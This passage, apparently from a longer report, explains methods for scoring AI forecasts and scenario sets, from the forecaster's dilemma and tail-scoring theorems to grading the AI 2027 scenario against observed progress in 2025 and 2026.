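A baseline can also depend on a condition that is hard to judge. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland gave a median date of January 2030 for an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo gave November 2027, and Halstead gave January 2029. All three assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. A grader would have to cancel all three forecasts if a government deliberately slowed development, but would be unsure whether the assumption had failed if a company paused for a few weeks.

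If a forecaster predicts what will happen both if a condition is met and if it isn't, one of the two forecasts will always get a score, though usually the less interesting one. Short-range conditional questions are more useful, such as whether an AI company's revenue will double by December if METR reports a certain time horizon by June. If a forecaster answers 100 such questions, and each condition has a 30% chance of being met within the year, about 30 will get scores. The scores show whether the forecaster reasons well from one development to another over a few months. They are weaker evidence of whether the forecaster can reason from superhuman AI to its effects on wages twenty years later.

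Early indicators are events that should happen sooner in some scenarios than in others. They help people revise the scenarios' probabilities, but they are a weak test of the conditional forecasts. The invented event in 2027, for example, was far more likely under rapid progress than under slow, and a grader can score its overall chance of 19.8%. Someone who gave the event a 20% chance in every scenario would get almost the same score, even though that person would have no reason to revise the scenarios' probabilities if it happened.

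Forecasters use indicators mainly to update their forecasts. By April 2026, new METR measurements had led Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project to shorten their estimates of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months. Kokotajlo moved to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, long before anyone could score their dates for an Automated Coder. They had also listed the indicators they would watch during 2026. If events kept pace with *AI 2027*, AI would be making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year, and the leading AI company would have annual revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion.

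Their list also shows that an indicator can be inconclusive. Under the timelines model they published with *AI 2027*, keeping pace with the scenario meant an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Under their newer model it meant about a year, some 17 times as long. A two-month horizon would therefore be ahead of the scenario under the older model and well behind it under the newer one. They expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether AI would take off in 2027. The measurements may also get worse. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

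### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a type of disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 90% every year and another says 5%. Their Brier scores are:

| | Years with a disaster (5%) | Years without one (95%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Always says 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

The second forecaster is right about the risk and has a much better average score. But people tend to check who predicted a disaster only after one happens, and in those cases the first forecaster always scores better. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and collected examples from the press. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, Italian prosecutors tried six scientists and an official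 for failing to warn the public. A court sentenced them to six years in prison, and the scientists were cleared only in 2015.

Cancelling a conditional question when its condition fails is harmless, because the forecaster was asked to assume the condition. But cancelling a question because the outcome wasn't extreme changes which answer scores best. If only outcomes above some threshold count, forecasters do best by assigning no probability below the threshold and scaling up the probability above it, which means treating the disaster as certain and giving their real beliefs only about its size.

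To show how large the effect can be, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes in which a third of the variance was predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, the "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to the perfect forecast. The table gives their average continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS).

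| | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme outcomes when the predictable part was large enough. The dilemma arises when little is predictable, as is probably the case for most long-range questions about AI.

A simple safeguard is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. Disaster struck in only 5% of the years in which the first forecaster gave it a 90% chance. Similarly, after METR's October estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, readers deciding whether to trust someone who predicted it could check everything that person had forecast with equal confidence, including events that never happened.

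Graders can also use a weighted score that keeps every case but emphasizes extremes. A weighted CRPS, for example, counts only the part of the score that comes from values above a threshold. A false alarm still worsens the forecaster's score. In the simulation, the extremist scored 0.575, the perfect forecaster 0.018 and the unconditional forecaster 0.019. The weighted score therefore penalized the extremist heavily but barely separated the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were not clearly better than the ordinary logarithmic score at telling a correct forecast from an incorrect one.

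### How many questions it takes to check a small probability

Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unlikely events a 1% chance, another gives each a 3% chance, and the second is right. Each time an event happens, it is three times as probable under the second forecast, which adds ln 3, or 1.099, to that forecaster's lead in logarithmic score. Each time one doesn't happen, the lead shrinks by ln(0.99/0.97), or 0.0204. The average gain per question is:

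0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132

A lead of ln 20, or about 3.0, means that the results are 20 times as probable under the second forecast as under the first. Reaching it takes 3.0/0.0132, or about 230 questions on average. Using another scoring rule wouldn't reduce that number. Lerch and colleagues point out that comparing total logarithmic scores is closely related to the likelihood ratio test, the most powerful test for choosing between two fully specified forecasts.

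If one forecaster says 1%, another says 3%, and the first is right, it takes about 325 questions to tell them apart, because the evidence is mainly events not happening. Telling 30% from 10% takes only about 20 questions, though the ratio between the probabilities is the same. If 30 events each have a true probability of 3%, there is a 40% chance that none happens, and the forecaster who said 1% would then score slightly better.

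The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which is unlikely for questions about AI disasters. Suppose each question is whether a particular AI company will have a catastrophic accident in a given year. With five leading companies, 230 questions would take 46 years, and the technology would change radically in that time. The companies also use similar methods, so their accidents would probably be correlated. If humans went extinct, no one would be left to credit a forecaster who had given extinction a high probability.

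### A theorem about tails

With enough independent questions, graders could check the probability of passing a fixed threshold, such as growth above 10%. The shape of the tail, meaning how quickly the probability falls as outcomes become more extreme, is harder to check. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts by the shape of their tails.

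Their theorem concerns a collection of distributions that includes every mixture of its members, and any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores. Let G be the true distribution, and suppose that some distribution in the collection has a heavier tail than G. Then for every ε > 0, however small, the collection contains a forecast H whose tail is not equivalent to G's, and yet:

|expected score of H − expected score of G| ≤ ε

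Both expectations are calculated assuming that outcomes follow G. Two tails are equivalent if they have the same upper endpoint, which may be infinite, and the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding x converges to a positive, finite number as x approaches that endpoint.

The proof mixes a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution F into the true distribution G, giving H = (1 − λ)G + λF. The expected score changes by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, so a small enough λ makes the change arbitrarily small. But because F has the heavier tail, its share of H still outweighs G's far enough out, however small λ is.

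The two growth curves from earlier, which shared a 10th-to-90th percentile range, show how little the CRPS can penalize errors in the tail. Suppose the normal curve is the true distribution, and a forecaster mixes in the Student t with a weight of one in a million. The expected CRPS gets worse by less than a trillionth of a percentage point. But the forecaster now gives growth above 15% a probability of about one in a billion, which is millions of times the true probability, and this ratio grows without limit as the growth threshold rises.

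Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the true distribution still has the best expected score, but its margin can be too small to detect in any real record. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem.

In the same paper, Brehmer and Strokorb proved that no scoring function makes the true highest possible outcome the unique best answer, so a grader who asks experts for a worst case can't reward them for naming it honestly. A grader can reward honest answers about a very high percentile, such as the 99th, or about the average of the outcomes beyond it if the forecaster states both numbers. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that these are often what people want to know, but warn that realistic samples may still be too small.

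### Two ways to examine the tail itself

Allen and colleagues propose checking calibration in the tail directly. Suppose a weather service issues 1,000 daily forecasts that on average give a 2% chance of more than 50 millimetres of rain. Rain should exceed 50 millimetres on about 20 of those days. If it does so on 30, the "occurrence ratio" of observed to expected days is 1.5, and the forecasts understate the chance of extreme rain.

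The second check is severity. For each of the 30 days, the grader takes the forecast's distribution for rain above 50 millimetres and finds the percentile at which the actual amount fell. If the forecasts are right about severity, these percentiles are spread evenly, with about three days in the top tenth. Ten days in the top tenth would mean that the forecasts underestimate how heavy the rain is when it exceeds 50 millimetres. A forecast is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the percentiles approach an even spread as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome.

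Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who doubles every probability above the threshold gets the severity of extreme days right but overestimates how often they occur. Another might predict the right average number of extreme days but expect them on the wrong days, and so misjudge how severe each one will be.

Ratios can show errors that scores can't because they don't shrink along with the probabilities. In the contaminated growth forecast, the true chance of growth above 15% divided by the forecast chance is less than one millionth, an obvious error, even though the difference between the two chances is negligible. But the definition describes a limit, and a grader with finite data has to stop raising the threshold when the extreme cases run out. There are plenty of such cases for rain in Europe, which Allen and colleagues use as their case study, but the post-war record has none for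 five-year American growth near 10%.

In March 2026, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger's *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* proposed applying proper scoring rules to only the largest observations, each divided by a threshold. The threshold is the largest observation left out. If the data are heavy-tailed, the chance that one of these ratios exceeds x is close to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. The grader uses the ratios to score the exponent that each forecast implies.

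Suppose the five largest losses in a record are 100, 60, 30, 25 and 20. Dividing the first four by 20 gives 5, 3, 1.5 and 1.25. The logarithmic score for each ratio x is (α + 1) ln x − ln α, where α is the forecast's tail exponent and lower scores are better. The four scores add up to 6.7 for an exponent of 1 and 9.0 for an exponent of 3, so the heavier tail, with exponent 1, fits better by odds of about 10 to 1. The best-scoring exponent is 1.2, and the Hill estimator, a standard formula in extreme value theory, gives the same value.

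Contamination no longer works here, because a forecast that gives even a millionth of its weight to a heavier tail has that tail's exponent, and the grader scores it as heavy-tailed. The threshold also has to rise as the record grows, because a fixed threshold would keep testing the same part of the distribution.

A drawback of scoring only the exponent is that two forecasts that agree on it get the same score, even if one expects disasters ten times as often. The method also applies only to heavy tails, and its theory assumes that all the observations come from one unchanging distribution. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger tried it on injury claims from American car insurance, where splitting the claims by one policyholder characteristic changed the forecasts' ranking, while splitting them by another did not. Insurers have thousands of such claims, but forecasters of AI disasters have no comparable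 record. Because AI changes every year, the disasters in a future record might not all come from one distribution.

### Grading *AI 2027*

A story about the future contains many kinds of claims, most without a stated probability, so graders can't simply apply a scoring rule to it. Lifland and Kokotajlo's method is instead to write a detailed trajectory, wait, estimate how fast events are moving along it, and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. A multiplier of 1 means events are moving as fast as forecast, and 0.5 means half as fast.

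For example, the scenario predicted that the leading company's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI's reached that level by October. Counting from publication in April, that took about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

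The overall figure for 2025 was about 65%, but it depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The latter figures were higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures because they consider computing power a less direct sign of progress than ability. This choice is reasonable, and it made their own scenario look less accurate.

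Scores on single items could be just as sensitive. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 104% as fast as in a central trajectory from the original model, but 66% as fast as in the curve the group first published, which contained an error. The measure of how much AI speeds up research scored badly largely because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. AI Futures Project acknowledged in a reply to a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

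In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. Progress may have sped up, but they had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come out so low. They judged the scenario accurate about coding in early 2026 but less accurate about mid-2026, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. This measure had previously been well behind the scenario, and the change partly reflects how rough all estimates of it are.

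Other graders have used different standards. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review from autumn 2025, put progress about one month behind the scenario, since everything predicted for August had essentially happened by the end of September. Because the scenario was only five months old in August, a one-month delay means progress ran at about 83% of the scenario's pace. Naam used the time horizons that companies report from their own work and found the scenario's figures at 80% success to be more than 110 times too long.

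An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. AI agents gather the evidence, and the person who runs the tracker approves each change of status. In 2026, after about a year, it listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of all the predictions, 61% of the testable ones, and 87% if the "emerging" ones are also excluded. The tracker's creator thinks that risks are arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. The main example is that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before an AI does so in the story. This pattern is suggestive at best, because only three predictions are ahead of schedule.

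### What a grade means for one story among many

Kokotajlo and colleagues presented *AI 2027* as "one of many possible futures", though they aimed for accuracy. In the post *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, suggested reading it as about the 80th percentile for speed. On that reading, the writers thought reality had about an 80% chance of being slower, so progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace is no surprise.

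Their median dates for AGI roughly indicate how fast they expected progress to be. Counting from April 2025 to the middle of each year, the scenario's 2027 was 27 months away, Kokotajlo's median of 2028 was 39 and Lifland's of 2031 was 75. If progress were steady, Kokotajlo's median would imply 27/39, or 69%, of the scenario's pace, and Lifland's would imply 27/75, or 36%. The 65% measured for 2025 was close to what Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected. A headline describing AI as "behind *AI 2027*" would have wrongly suggested that progress was also slower than Lifland expected.

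A high share of confirmed predictions also gives a scenario little support if rival scenarios made the same predictions. Suppose *AI 2027* gave each of ten independent developments a 90% chance, and a slower scenario gave each an 80% chance. If all ten happen, the likelihood ratio in favour of *AI 2027* is only (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3 to 1. Much of what *AI 2027* described for 2025, such as unreliable agents and rising revenue, would also be consistent with a decade of slow AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that one passage was already true when they published it.

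The claims that distinguish a scenario from others are usually the last that can be checked. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a detailed account of rapid AI progress, has this problem. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists its prediction of AGI by 2027 as open, and its predictions of an intelligence explosion and superintelligence as pending.

### Testing the span of a scenario set

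A grader can score a set of scenarios by checking whether events fell inside the range the set covered, even if no single scenario came true. The 1978 range for world oil demand that Wack cited failed this test within six years. Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projections would fail it on China, because they had set aside the possibility that its economy would grow at 10% a year.

A pass means little unless we know how often to expect one. If the builders drew three scenario values at random from an accurate distribution, the outcome would be equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four numbers, so it would fall within the range of the scenarios half the time. With k scenarios, the chance is (k − 1)/(k + 1), or 67% for five. Builders who choose their scenarios to cover the possibilities should pass more often, but they can also pass by making the range very wide.

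One solution is for scenario builders to say in advance how often outcomes should fall inside their range, and to accept a penalty for the range's width. For a 90% range, a proper penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses the range. In Korinek and colleagues' three cases, growth in 2030 runs from 2.4% to 15.4%. Treated as a 90% range, this would receive a penalty of 13 for any outcome inside it. A range of 1% to 5% would receive a penalty of 4 if growth were 3%, and 64 if growth were 8%.

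Those three cases also show why the choice of quantity matters. Their headline results compare GDP with what it would be without AI, which nobody will ever observe. Growth is observable, but it depends on much besides AI. If growth in 2030 follows the normal curve fitted to the economists' range for the preceding years, it has about a 43% chance of falling below 2.4%, and an ordinary recession would be enough to push it there. The set of scenarios would then fail for a reason its builders never meant it to cover. To make the test fair, they would have to put an uncertainty range around each scenario.

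Checking each quantity separately can also make a set of scenarios look better than it was. Judged by the outlook in November, the Bank of England's April 2026 scenarios would pass a check of peak inflation alone, but they would fail a joint check because none of them combined much higher energy prices with weak second-round effects, as that outlook did.

The AI scenario sets mostly describe 2030, so they can't be fully tested for years. Todd provides a rough substitute by observing that the past 18 months of progress fell between what AI experts expected and what the heads of AI companies expected. A set that included both views would have passed, while one built only from expert opinion would have underestimated progress. Scenario builders could get earlier results by publishing each scenario's values for 2027 and 2028 and the combinations they consider impossible.
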